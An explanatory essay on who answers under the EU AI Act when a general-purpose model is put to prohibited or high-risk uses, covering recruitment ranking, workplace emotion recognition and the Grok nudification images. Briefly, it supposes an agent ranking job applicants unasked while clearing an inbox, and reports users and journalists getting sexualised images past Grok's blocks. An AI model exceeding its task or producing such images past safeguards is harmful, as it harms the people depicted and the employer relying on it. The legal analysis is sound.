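# Who is responsible when a general-purpose AI model is put to a banned or high-risk use

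## Models, providers, deployers and the uses the law restricts

A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many different products. Its maker does not decide in advance what it will be used for. One customer might use it to draft letters, and another to score loan applicants or read faces on a video call. Some uses are illegal in the European Union, some are legal only under strict conditions, and some break the maker's own terms. When a customer chooses a restricted use, responsibility could fall on the customer, the company that made the model or any firm between them.

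The main legal text on the question is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended it and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Under the Act, a company's duties depend mostly on its role and on how the system is used.

### Models, systems and the companies around them

End users can do little with a model until somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The result is an AI system. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the Act for software engineers, gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's model, and ChatGPT, the chatbot built on it at the time. ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system, meaning that it is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. If a firm builds the same model into a tool that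 only sorts invoices, that tool is an ordinary AI system. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. The European Commission, the EU's executive, expects them typically to count as systems because they usually have some kind of interface.

The Act places duties at both levels, and different companies can sit at each, as the law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models*. The Act's own definitions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page reproduces as amended, give the roles that matter here:

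- A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for money or free of charge. "Model provider" means the maker of the model only.
- A downstream provider builds a general-purpose model, usually someone else's, into its own AI system.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

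One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is the model provider of GPT-4 and the system provider of ChatGPT. A company that builds a tool only for its own staff can also hold two roles, because the Act's phrase "putting into service" covers supply for a company's own use. A bank that builds another company's model into an in-house credit tool, under the bank's own name, is therefore both a downstream provider and a deployer. Many businesses that think of themselves as customers are probably in this position.

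### Banned uses and high-risk uses

Article 5 of the Act lists the prohibited practices. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. Another is the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build a facial recognition database. A third is inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The AI Omnibus added prohibitions on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts these two as one practice, for a total of nine.

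Most of these bans cover both supplying and using a system, but the wording for the two sometimes differs. In the text of Article 5 that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the phrase "for this specific purpose" qualifies the ban on putting into service a system that infers emotions in the workplace, but not the ban on using one. A company that uses a general tool to infer its employees' emotions therefore breaks the rule, whatever the vendor sold the tool for. It is much less clear whether the vendor also breaks it.

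High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. Among other things, the provider must run a risk-management system, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates and that need a third party's approval, such as the AI in a surgical robot. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, assessing creditworthiness, and watching students for cheating during tests.

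Nearly every entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page begins "AI systems intended to be used", so it matters a great deal whose intention counts. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If a vendor sells a chat assistant for drafting and summarising, and a recruiter pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five, that use is outside the intended purpose in the vendor's documents, but it is easily foreseeable.

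The law firm White & Case, in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), complained that the definition of misuse depends on an intention without explaining whether it is the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's, or whether it must be stated in advance. The first half of the complaint looks overstated, since the definition of intended purpose names the provider and lists the documents that count. The second half is stronger, because if a vendor presents its product as good for almost anything, its documents give little indication of which uses it intended. For now, the provider makes the assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

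### How a model ends up in a restricted use

Repurposing means putting a general-purpose model or system to a banned, high-risk or contractually forbidden use that its provider did not intend. Providers usually set the contractual limits in an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden or restricted uses that binds customers through a contract or licence. Customers repurpose models or systems in four main ways, and the provider keeps a different amount of control in each.

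| Route | What the customer does | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chat product | Gives an existing assistant a new task by typing a request, uploading files or connecting a mailbox | The accounts, the filters and the running service |
| API, a connection through which other software sends requests to the model | Builds its own product around the model | The model and access to it, though not the customer's product or what happens to the answers |
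| Fine-tuning, or further training on the customer's own examples | Changes how the model behaves | The training service and the hosting, if the work happens on the provider's servers |
| Downloaded weights | Runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines | The licence terms, and whatever safeguards it built in before release |

A customer can repurpose a finished chat product without a programmer or new software, by changing what they ask it to do. If the customer downloads the model's weights instead, the provider may never learn that the customer exists.

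A model provider has duties under the Act whichever channel it uses to distribute the model. Hermanns and colleagues list software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies. What a regulator can reasonably expect of the provider after release varies, as the European Union acknowledges in recital 12 of the AI Omnibus, which concerns the two new prohibitions. Providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, might have to monitor and report misuse. For all releases, including open-source releases, the corrective measures that count as reasonable depend on how the provider released the system.

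A customer that fine-tunes a general-purpose model changes the model itself. Under Commission guidance of July 2025, which CMS summarises, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version only in some cases. In other cases, the customer can change the model's behaviour without taking on the model provider's duties.

### An employer and its assistant

For example, an employer might subscribe to a general-purpose assistant that the vendor sells for office work such as drafting, searching and summarising. The employer's recruiters connect the assistant to their recruitment inbox and ask it to rank the applicants. Later, managers give it recordings of the team's video calls and ask which employees seem angry or unhappy. The employer is the deployer in both cases. The vendor is the provider of the system, and may or may not have made the underlying model.

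Ranking applicants is a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples, includes a tool that scores candidates and produces a shortlist. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the rankings are a main input to the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews, or files CVs in a database that recruiters can search, is exempt as a narrow procedural task. The employer could therefore have had the same assistant sort the CVs in the same inbox into folders without coming under the high-risk rules, which apply once the request includes a sentence asking for a ranking.

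Reading emotions from the calls is a prohibited practice. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 discuss a very similar case. The trade publication HRD, in *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, quotes a passage under which employers may not infer the emotions of hybrid teams from the voices and images of their video calls. The guidelines also rule out using cameras in a supermarket to track whether its staff are happy.

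The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or a person's way of typing (Lewis Silkin, *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices*, 2025). It would not apply if the managers had given the assistant a written transcript. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists inferring emotions from text among its permitted examples. The employer could still have obligations under the Act, because Annex III separately covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The exemption for text is also not settled. Article 5 refers to inferring emotions without mentioning biometric data, and the limit comes from reading it together with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The guidelines adopt that reading, but they are non-binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines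 on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, as the Future of Privacy Forum stresses in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. A call centre that analyses its customers' voices for anger is outside the ban, though Annex III makes emotion recognition a high-risk use. The call centre breaks the law if it uses the same software on the employees who take the calls.

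### Dates and fines

The Act's rules start to apply in stages, and the AI Omnibus moved several of the dates. The timetable below follows the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that the Parliament updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight older prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of general-purpose model providers |
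| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

The older prohibitions were thus law for eighteen months before the rules on enforcing them applied, which is one reason to expect little case law yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I, but the EU postponed them, largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

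In December 2026, the employer's analysis of the video calls is illegal, but its ranking of applicants does not yet trigger the Act's high-risk duties, although data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to it. Even in December 2027, the ranking may not come under those duties straight away. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. It is hard to tell from the Act's text how that rule treats an old assistant that becomes high-risk only because a customer finds a new use for it.

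The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and White & Case confirm that the higher figure applies. The percentage therefore sets the maximum once turnover passes EUR 500 million. For most other breaches, including those of the high-risk duties, the maximum is EUR 15 million or 3%, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the consolidated text. This lower maximum also applies to model providers.

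The employer and the vendor may face different regulators. Under the amended Article 75, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has sole charge, with some exceptions, of systems whose provider also made the underlying model. This applies only to the provider, and a deployer outside the provider's corporate group stays with its national authority. If the vendor in the example built its own model, the AI Office would examine the vendor's part in the event and a national authority would examine the employer's.

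### Four views of who should answer

There are four main positions on who should be responsible in cases like this one. The first is that the deployer should be responsible because it chose the use. Article 25(1) of the Act already takes a similar approach, passing a provider's duties to whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The second, opposing position is that the provider should guard against the uses it can foresee, as the two new prohibitions require when a system lacks reasonable safeguards against a foreseeable output. The third would divide the duties according to what each party controls and knows, so a provider would owe more for a chat product on its own servers than for weights that a stranger downloaded. The fourth leaves the division to the contract, in which the parties assign each duty and can add an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the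 other's losses from specified claims.

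## The case that the deployer who chooses the use should answer for it

An employer can use an AI assistant to file CVs into folders in the morning and to rank the same CVs in the afternoon. Only the ranking is a high-risk use. The model, software and vendor are the same for both tasks, and the vendor probably does not know that the use has changed. On this view, the employer's decision created the risk, so the employer should carry the duties that come with it.

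### Why the use matters more than the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a technical version of this argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. The text of a good phishing email looks like ordinary business correspondence. The harm comes from the link and the false sender, and the model that drafted the text may have had no information about either. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that many defences have to be placed downstream of the model, for example in email filters. They were writing about technical safeguards, not legal duties, but the same reasoning applies to hiring. A request to compare five people's experience and name the best two could come from a recruiter or from someone choosing conference speakers.

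The employer also has the facts needed for a serious risk assessment. It knows what the job involves, who tends to apply, and whether anyone reads the CVs at the bottom of the list. A vendor could test whether its assistant ranks applicants fairly, but it would have to choose which applicants and jobs to test, and a result for warehouse staff might mean little for nurses. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, points out that the Act's high-risk rules depend on a conformity assessment, a check before release that a system meets the requirements for its intended purpose. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, so there is no agreed baseline against which to judge a new use.

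The other main argument is the cost of holding the maker responsible instead. Annex III covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, and most of them contain several separate uses. If the maker of a drafting assistant had to meet the high-risk requirements for everything a customer might do with it, it would need evidence about marking exams and assessing loan applicants before it could sell a tool for writing letters. It could reuse some of the work from one use to the next, so the cost would not rise in proportion to the number of uses. But a small company could hardly meet the requirements at all, and a large one might decide to block useful functions in Europe instead.

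Model providers made this case while the EU was negotiating the Act. The original proposal dealt with AI for a limited number of purposes, and as Hermanns and colleagues recount, the EU added general-purpose AI under pressure from the arrival of large language models in late 2022. *TIME* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials the year before that its model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also reported that Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose, not on those that build general-purpose systems. All three companies stood to save money at their customers' expense under the rule they wanted. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at what customers would have to do under that rule.

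### The three triggers in Article 25(1)

Article 25(1) of the Act puts much of this view into law. It lists three circumstances in which a deployer, or another company in the supply chain, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The AI Omnibus changed other parts of the article but not these three, according to the marked-up text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page.

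Under point (a), a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. For example, a recruitment agency becomes the provider if it buys a CV-ranking tool and offers it to clients under its own brand. The agency and the original vendor can agree to divide the duties differently. Of the three points, only (a) mentions this possibility.

Point (b) covers a substantial modification of a system that is already high-risk and stays so. The Act defines this as a change that the first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects either the system's compliance or the purpose it was assessed for. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in their performance reviews and attendance records,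 and adds a function that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification. He is less sure about smaller changes, such as using the tool for every job the retailer advertises, retraining it on the last twelve months of applications, or changing the scoring weights in the vendor's own settings menu. The answer depends largely on how many changes the vendor anticipated in the first assessment. Anticipating more of them takes the vendor more work at the start but leaves its customers less to do later.

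Point (c) matters most for general-purpose tools. It applies to companies that "modify the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose AI system", and thereby make it high-risk. In Schnurr's clearest example, a company licenses a chat system and builds a recruiting tool around it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a fixed prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though nobody has altered the chat system technically.

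A company that builds its recruiting tool directly on a model is already a provider without point (c), like the bank with its in-house credit tool. Point (c) applies to companies that give a finished system a new purpose, and only if the system was not already high-risk. If the vendor's marketing had already made the assistant high-risk, a question for a later section, the employer would remain an ordinary deployer.

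Once one of the triggers applies, the original vendor stops being the provider of that specific system, and the main duties move to the new provider rather than being shared. The original vendor must still help the new provider, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker of the underlying model keeps its separate duties for the model.

### What the new provider owes

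The change of role matters because a provider's duties are much heavier than a deployer's. The table compares these duties for a private employer that ranks job applicants. The middle column gives the deployer's duties under Article 26, and the right-hand column gives the provider's duties under Articles 9 to 17 and the later articles on assessment and monitoring.

| Subject | Deployer of someone else's high-risk system | Provider of the system |
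|---|---|---|
| Risk | Watch how the system works in use, and stop using it if it seems to present a serious risk | Run a risk-management process for as long as the system exists |
| Data | Check that the data it enters is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data | Manage the quality of the training, validation and test data |
| Documents | Follow the provider's instructions | Write the instructions and the technical documentation |
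| Logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Design the system to record events automatically |
| Human oversight | Appoint trained people with the authority to oversee the system | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| Before first use | Tell workers and their representatives, where the system affects them | Complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and register the system in an EU database |
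| After release | Report serious incidents, and tell applicants that it is using the system | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents |

An employer that becomes the provider is still the deployer too, so it has the duties of both. These include setting up a quality management system, with what the European Commission describes as an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Article 43 lets providers of employment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. The employer would still have to collect the evidence and sign the result, which is difficult for a company whose business is not AI, such as a shoe retailer.

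Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must cover who could be harmed and what the deployer will do if that happens. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, credits the European Parliament with securing this duty after a Commission proposal that, in his view, had not properly built fundamental rights into its risk categories. Parliament could draw on the human rights assessments that companies had long carried out for other projects, although Mantelero warns that there was little experience of doing them for AI.

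The duty to assess a system's effects on people has a narrow scope. For most Annex III uses, it applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also covers companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants has to carry out the assessment, but a private retailer generally does not. Most private employers are exempt, which is an odd result for anyone who favours deployer responsibility. If the deployer's great advantage is that it knows the people and the setting, assessing the effects on those people is the duty it is best able to fulfil.

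### Banned uses bind the deployer directly

Article 5 bans the use itself, so an employer that uses AI for a prohibited practice is responsible without first having to become a provider. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "use" broadly (paragraph 14) to include any misuse that amounts to a prohibited practice, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. In the Commission's example, the ban applies to an employer that uses AI to infer emotions at work, even if the provider has excluded this use in its contract.

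An employer that has its AI assistant analyse emotions in the team's video calls cannot defend itself by citing the vendor's terms. The use is illegal even if the terms allow emotion recognition, and if they prohibit it, the employer has also broken its contract. Arguing that the use was unforeseeable would not help either, because foreseeability matters to what a provider must consider before release and does not affect the ban on use.

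The guidelines also help identify the deployer within a large organisation. The European Commission interprets a deployer's authority over a system as responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used in practice, which is close to the moral argument for this view. When managers act within the company's procedures and under its control, the deployer is the company, not the managers. The company is still the deployer if it hires contractors to run the system on its behalf.

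It is less clear who counts as the deployer when a manager ignores the company's rules and uploads the recordings to a personal account. The Commission's reason for not treating individual employees as deployers no longer applies, because the manager is acting outside the company's procedures. The exemption for private users does not fit well either, because it covers only purely personal, non-professional activity, and checking a team's mood is part of a manager's job. An authority would have to decide whether the company had enough control over its staff to count as the deployer. Such cases are probably common, because people can easily open an account with a chat assistant.

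The vendor may still be responsible, but the law on deployers is simpler here than anywhere else in the Act. The employer can avoid liability by not using the assistant this way, which requires no information about the model.

### Documenting a model from the outside

High-risk uses are harder for the employer, because a provider has to know things about its system that the employer may be unable to find out. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using a hypothetical recruitment system that relies on another company's general-purpose model without further training. The group included researchers from three institutions in Pisa, along with software developers and compliance staff from Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank.

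The system has five stages:

1. It extracts structured information, such as skills and past jobs, from the CVs and the job description.
2. It turns this information into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
3. It scores each applicant. One common method is cosine similarity, which measures how closely the applicant's vector and the job's vector point in the same direction. Another is simply to ask a language model for a recommendation.
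4. It ranks the applicants by score and produces a shortlist.
5. A recruiter makes the final decision.

Punzi and colleagues turned the legal requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and the list of technical documentation in Annex IV into a checklist of questions for a company building such a system. They found that the company would struggle to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, both before and after release. If the model is closed, its maker may treat the information as a trade secret. Even if the model is open, working out how it reached a particular result can be hard. As a result, an employer that buys the tool can't supervise it properly, and applicants may be unable to get the explanation of the decision that Article 86 of the Act entitles them to.

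The study doesn't measure how many companies fail to comply. Punzi and colleagues deliberately chose the most difficult design, which uses a general-purpose model at several critical stages, and left empirical testing to later work. Recruitment software does not have to work this way. Older systems that compare weighted keywords are much easier to check, because a developer can see which words raised an applicant's score. However, they are worse at recognising when two differently worded CVs describe the same experience.

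The employer with the chat assistant is in a worse position than the company in the study. A company that builds a recruitment system can separate the five stages and test each one. When a recruiter pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five, the first four stages happen inside a single reply. The assistant may give reasons for its choices, but those reasons are also generated text and may not describe how it produced the ranking.

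The employer can still carry out some of a provider's duties. It can submit the same CV under different names and see whether the ranking changes. It can compare the assistant's shortlists with those of experienced recruiters, keep a record of every request and answer, and make sure that someone reads the CVs the assistant ranked low. These tests need no access to the model, and the employer can run them on its own jobs and applicants, which the vendor cannot. The data requirements are harder to meet, because the employer did not choose the training data and probably can't find out what was in it. It also can't promise that the system will behave the same way next month if the vendor is free to replace the model.

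Technical standards would normally help a company in this position. The European Parliament notes that a high-risk system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so a company with no AI engineers could follow a published method instead of inventing one. But most of those standards are not finished yet.

A defender of deployer responsibility can reply that the employer could buy a ranking tool from a vendor that has already done the assessment and written the documentation, and then it has only a deployer's duties. An employer that can't document a chat assistant should not be ranking people with it. On this reading, the burden of becoming a provider is intended to push companies away from improvised high-risk uses and towards tools that somebody has checked.

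I find no fault with that reply as far as deliberate decisions go.

 It works less well for a company that doesn't know it has become a provider, and with a general-purpose assistant that could easily happen.

### Whether a new use changes the intended purpose

Point (c) applies to a company that modifies a system's intended purpose. A recruiter who types a request into a chat window does not change the vendor's documents that define this purpose, so on a literal reading the recruiter has not modified the purpose. And if every use outside the intended purpose changed that purpose, the Act would seem not to need a separate term for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

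There is a good argument, though, that a deployer can trigger Article 25(1)(c) just by putting a general-purpose system to a new use. The provision covers deployers and expressly mentions general-purpose systems. Deployers rarely rewrite a vendor's documents, and they normally give a general-purpose system a new purpose by asking it to do something else. If this never counted as a change of purpose, point (c) would have little effect on the products where it seems most necessary.

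Schnurr describes cases in between that are hard to classify. In one, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. The HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare the candidates' skills and degrees systematically. In another, university teachers use an assistant to write sample solutions, which they use to grade exams by hand. Schnurr finds it unclear whether either organisation has become a provider. He warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, and companies that sell general-purpose assistants would not want their customers to worry about becoming providers. The warning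 is still reasonable, and it applies the model providers' old argument about cost to the companies that buy from them.

A high threshold also has a serious drawback, because the deployer's duties in Article 26 apply only to high-risk systems. If the recruiter's request does not change the assistant's purpose, and the vendor has not made the assistant high-risk itself, nobody owes any high-risk duties for the ranking. The employer would not even have to appoint someone to oversee it. Under a low threshold, a single chat request would require the same employer to carry out a full conformity assessment. The Act has no intermediate step in which a company that repurposes a tool takes on a deployer's duties but not a provider's. Such a step would suit many of these cases better than either result.

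The employer in the running example probably counts as a provider. It has connected the assistant to its recruitment inbox and asks for rankings as part of its hiring process, so its use looks more like Schnurr's purpose-built tool than like an occasional summary. A recruiter who once asked for a comparison of two finalists would be much harder to classify.

The case for deployer responsibility assumes that somebody chose the use, which may not be true with AI agents. Suppose the employer tells an agent to clear the backlog in the recruitment inbox, and the agent ranks the applicants as part of the task, although nobody asked for a ranking. Schnurr considers point (c) poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour in this way. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked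 actions where those actions serve a high-risk purpose. That helps to decide whether the ranking is high-risk, but not whether the employer or the vendor should answer for it. The employer arguably chose to give the agent access to job applications and accepted what might follow, but this is a weaker kind of choice than asking for a shortlist, and the vendor that designed the agent had at least as much influence over the outcome.

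The European Commission has promised to clarify these points in guidelines on how to apply Article 25, which Article 96 of the Act obliges it to issue. In December 2025 it announced that it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, along with a template for the fundamental rights assessment, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In its later draft guidelines on classification, the Commission restated the three triggers, told deployers to be mindful of them, and added in a footnote that separate guidelines would explain in more detail when each one applies. That draft was open for comments until 23 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. The separate guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December 2026,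 so for now employers have to judge for themselves whether a request to an assistant will make them its provider.

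## The case that the provider should guard against foreseeable uses

The vendor of an AI assistant may have thousands of business customers, and any of them could upload a recorded video call and ask which employees look unhappy. If only deployers carry the duty, each customer has to know and obey the law, and the authorities have to find those that don't. With one change to the product, the vendor could make it decline such requests for every customer the same day. On this view, a provider that can foresee a harmful use and prevent it at reasonable cost should have to do so, whatever its customers have promised in the contract.

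### Preventing harm at the source

A general-purpose product sells because customers find their own uses for it. The vendor earns the same subscription from a company that drafts letters with the assistant as from one that uses it to monitor employees' faces, without having to study either business. If other people bear all the damage from harmful uses, the vendor has little financial reason to prevent them. It can forbid them in its terms, but writing that clause takes almost no effort and doesn't change the product.

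In April 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published a policy brief called *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*. Its signatories, who included the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, opposed letting developers shed responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer. They argued that this would leave all responsibility to downstream companies that lacked the resources and access to deal with the risks. The study by Punzi and colleagues later supported the point about access, at least for its hypothetical recruitment system.

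The provider's duty would add to the deployer's, and the case for it is much stronger for some harms than for others. With Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, the provider has little information for judging whether the use is harmful. A realistic nude picture of a real classmate is harmful as soon as it exists, and the provider's software processes both the original photograph and the request to undress her. The only important fact missing is whether she agreed. A ranking of job applicants is closer to the phishing email.

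### What the Commission expected of providers in 2025

In paragraphs 39 to 41 of its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission derived a duty for providers from the eight older prohibitions, although these contain no separate rule about safeguards. A footnote gives the legal ground, which is that seven of the eight cover placing a system on the market or putting it into service, as well as using it. The eighth, on live facial recognition for law enforcement, covers only use.

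In paragraph 39, the Commission applies the prohibitions to general-purpose systems and asks each company to take the measures it is best placed to take. Under paragraph 40, a provider should not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, or that customers are reasonably likely to use directly in a prohibited way. The provider should build in effective, verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as they are feasible and proportionate. It should also exclude prohibited uses in its terms and tell deployers what human oversight the system needs. The Commission therefore does not accept a written exclusion as a substitute for safeguards.

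The example in paragraph 40 is a chatbot that may manipulate people and cause them significant harm. A shop that installs such a chatbot for customer service has not decided to deceive anyone, so nobody would be responsible under a rule that covered only a deployer's bad choices. The provider can address this risk before release through safer design, technical safeguards and controls for users.

In paragraph 41, the Commission expects less of providers where a prohibition depends on a very specific purpose, as the ban on emotion recognition does. Its example is a general-purpose system that can infer emotions. The provider may not know whether a customer is using that function in an office or whether the medical or safety exception applies. It may exclude the banned use in its terms and explain the rule in its instructions. If it learns that a particular customer is breaking the rule, it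 should take appropriate measures. It might learn this from a complaint, or from its own checks if it runs the platform. The Commission accepts that some monitoring may be appropriate, depending on how the provider supplies the system, but not general monitoring of what deployers do.

These duties are modest for the vendor of the employer's assistant. It should tell customers not to use the assistant to infer emotions at work. If an employee complains that managers are running team calls through the assistant, the vendor should respond, perhaps by warning the employer or blocking the function on the employer's account. It does not have to inspect every recording customers upload.

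Tying the duty to what a provider knows has a weakness, because a provider that never checks will seldom learn of banned or high-risk uses. The Commission did not specify how much checking it expects, and the technical limits on detecting such uses make that hard to settle.

The guidelines are non-binding, so an authority could fine a provider only for breaching Article 5 itself, and a court could reject the Commission's reading of that article. The Commission also says in paragraph 57 that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines. That advice is not easy to reconcile with a duty to install safeguards that Article 5 did not mention at the time.

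### The Grok images and the new prohibitions

The EU wrote a firmer rule after a scandal over Grok, an AI assistant that xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. Some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

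xAI's acceptable-use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people's likenesses. X limited the image function to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, announced technical blocks on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reported in February that its journalists could still get sexualised pictures out of Grok in some tests. The case is therefore good evidence that written terms fail on their own, and much weaker evidence that a provider can reliably fix the problem once it tries.

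*Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, lists formal investigations into such images by the European Commission, the British communications and data protection regulators, and the Irish Data Protection Commission. In February 2026, a joint statement representing 61 privacy authorities reminded both the organisations that develop image generators and those that use them of their legal duties, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

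None of the Act's eight prohibitions mentioned such images, but a bill to amend the Act, the AI Omnibus, was already under negotiation. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, before the scandal, mainly to simplify and postpone existing duties. According to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, the push for a ban was led by Michael McNamara, the Irish member who steered the bill through the European Parliament. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal in May 2026. According to Parliament's summary, the ban covers systems sold for making the material and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it. The second part matters for a product like Grok because its provider could say it sold a general assistant.

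The recitals of the final law mention "nudification" applications but do not name Grok. When the bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen argued for prevention in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, saying that removing content after the harm is done is not nearly enough.

### The test in Article 5(1a)

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. On their own, these points would ban any system that generates such material, no matter how hard its provider had worked to prevent it. Paragraph 1a, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute with the rest of the AI Omnibus, therefore limits when supplying a system breaks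 the law.

A provider breaks it if making such material is the system's intended purpose. For a system with any other purpose, supply is illegal only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The outcome results from the system itself, for instance from its training, its capabilities or the functions it offers users.
2. The outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
3. Users can get it without significant technical modification.
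4. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that somebody has observed or reported.

The law does not define "reproducible". It presumably excludes a freak result that nobody can get again and includes a prompt that works for most people who copy it. The condition about technical modification protects a provider whose model produces such images only after somebody has retrained it. It is less clear whether the condition also protects the provider when a user can download a ready-made add-on and install it in a minute. Installing the add-on takes no skill, but making it required technical work by somebody else.

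Under Recital 12, safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting use, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it. What counts as "reasonable" depends on the specific system. Measures are "adequate" if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Article 5(1a) seems stricter, since it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome. A provider would probably rely on the recital to defend a filter that stops 99 requests in 100, while a regulator would probably rely on the article to challenge it.

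The fourth condition also applies after release. A provider that launches with excellent filters can still break the law if it ignores reports that users have found a way round them.

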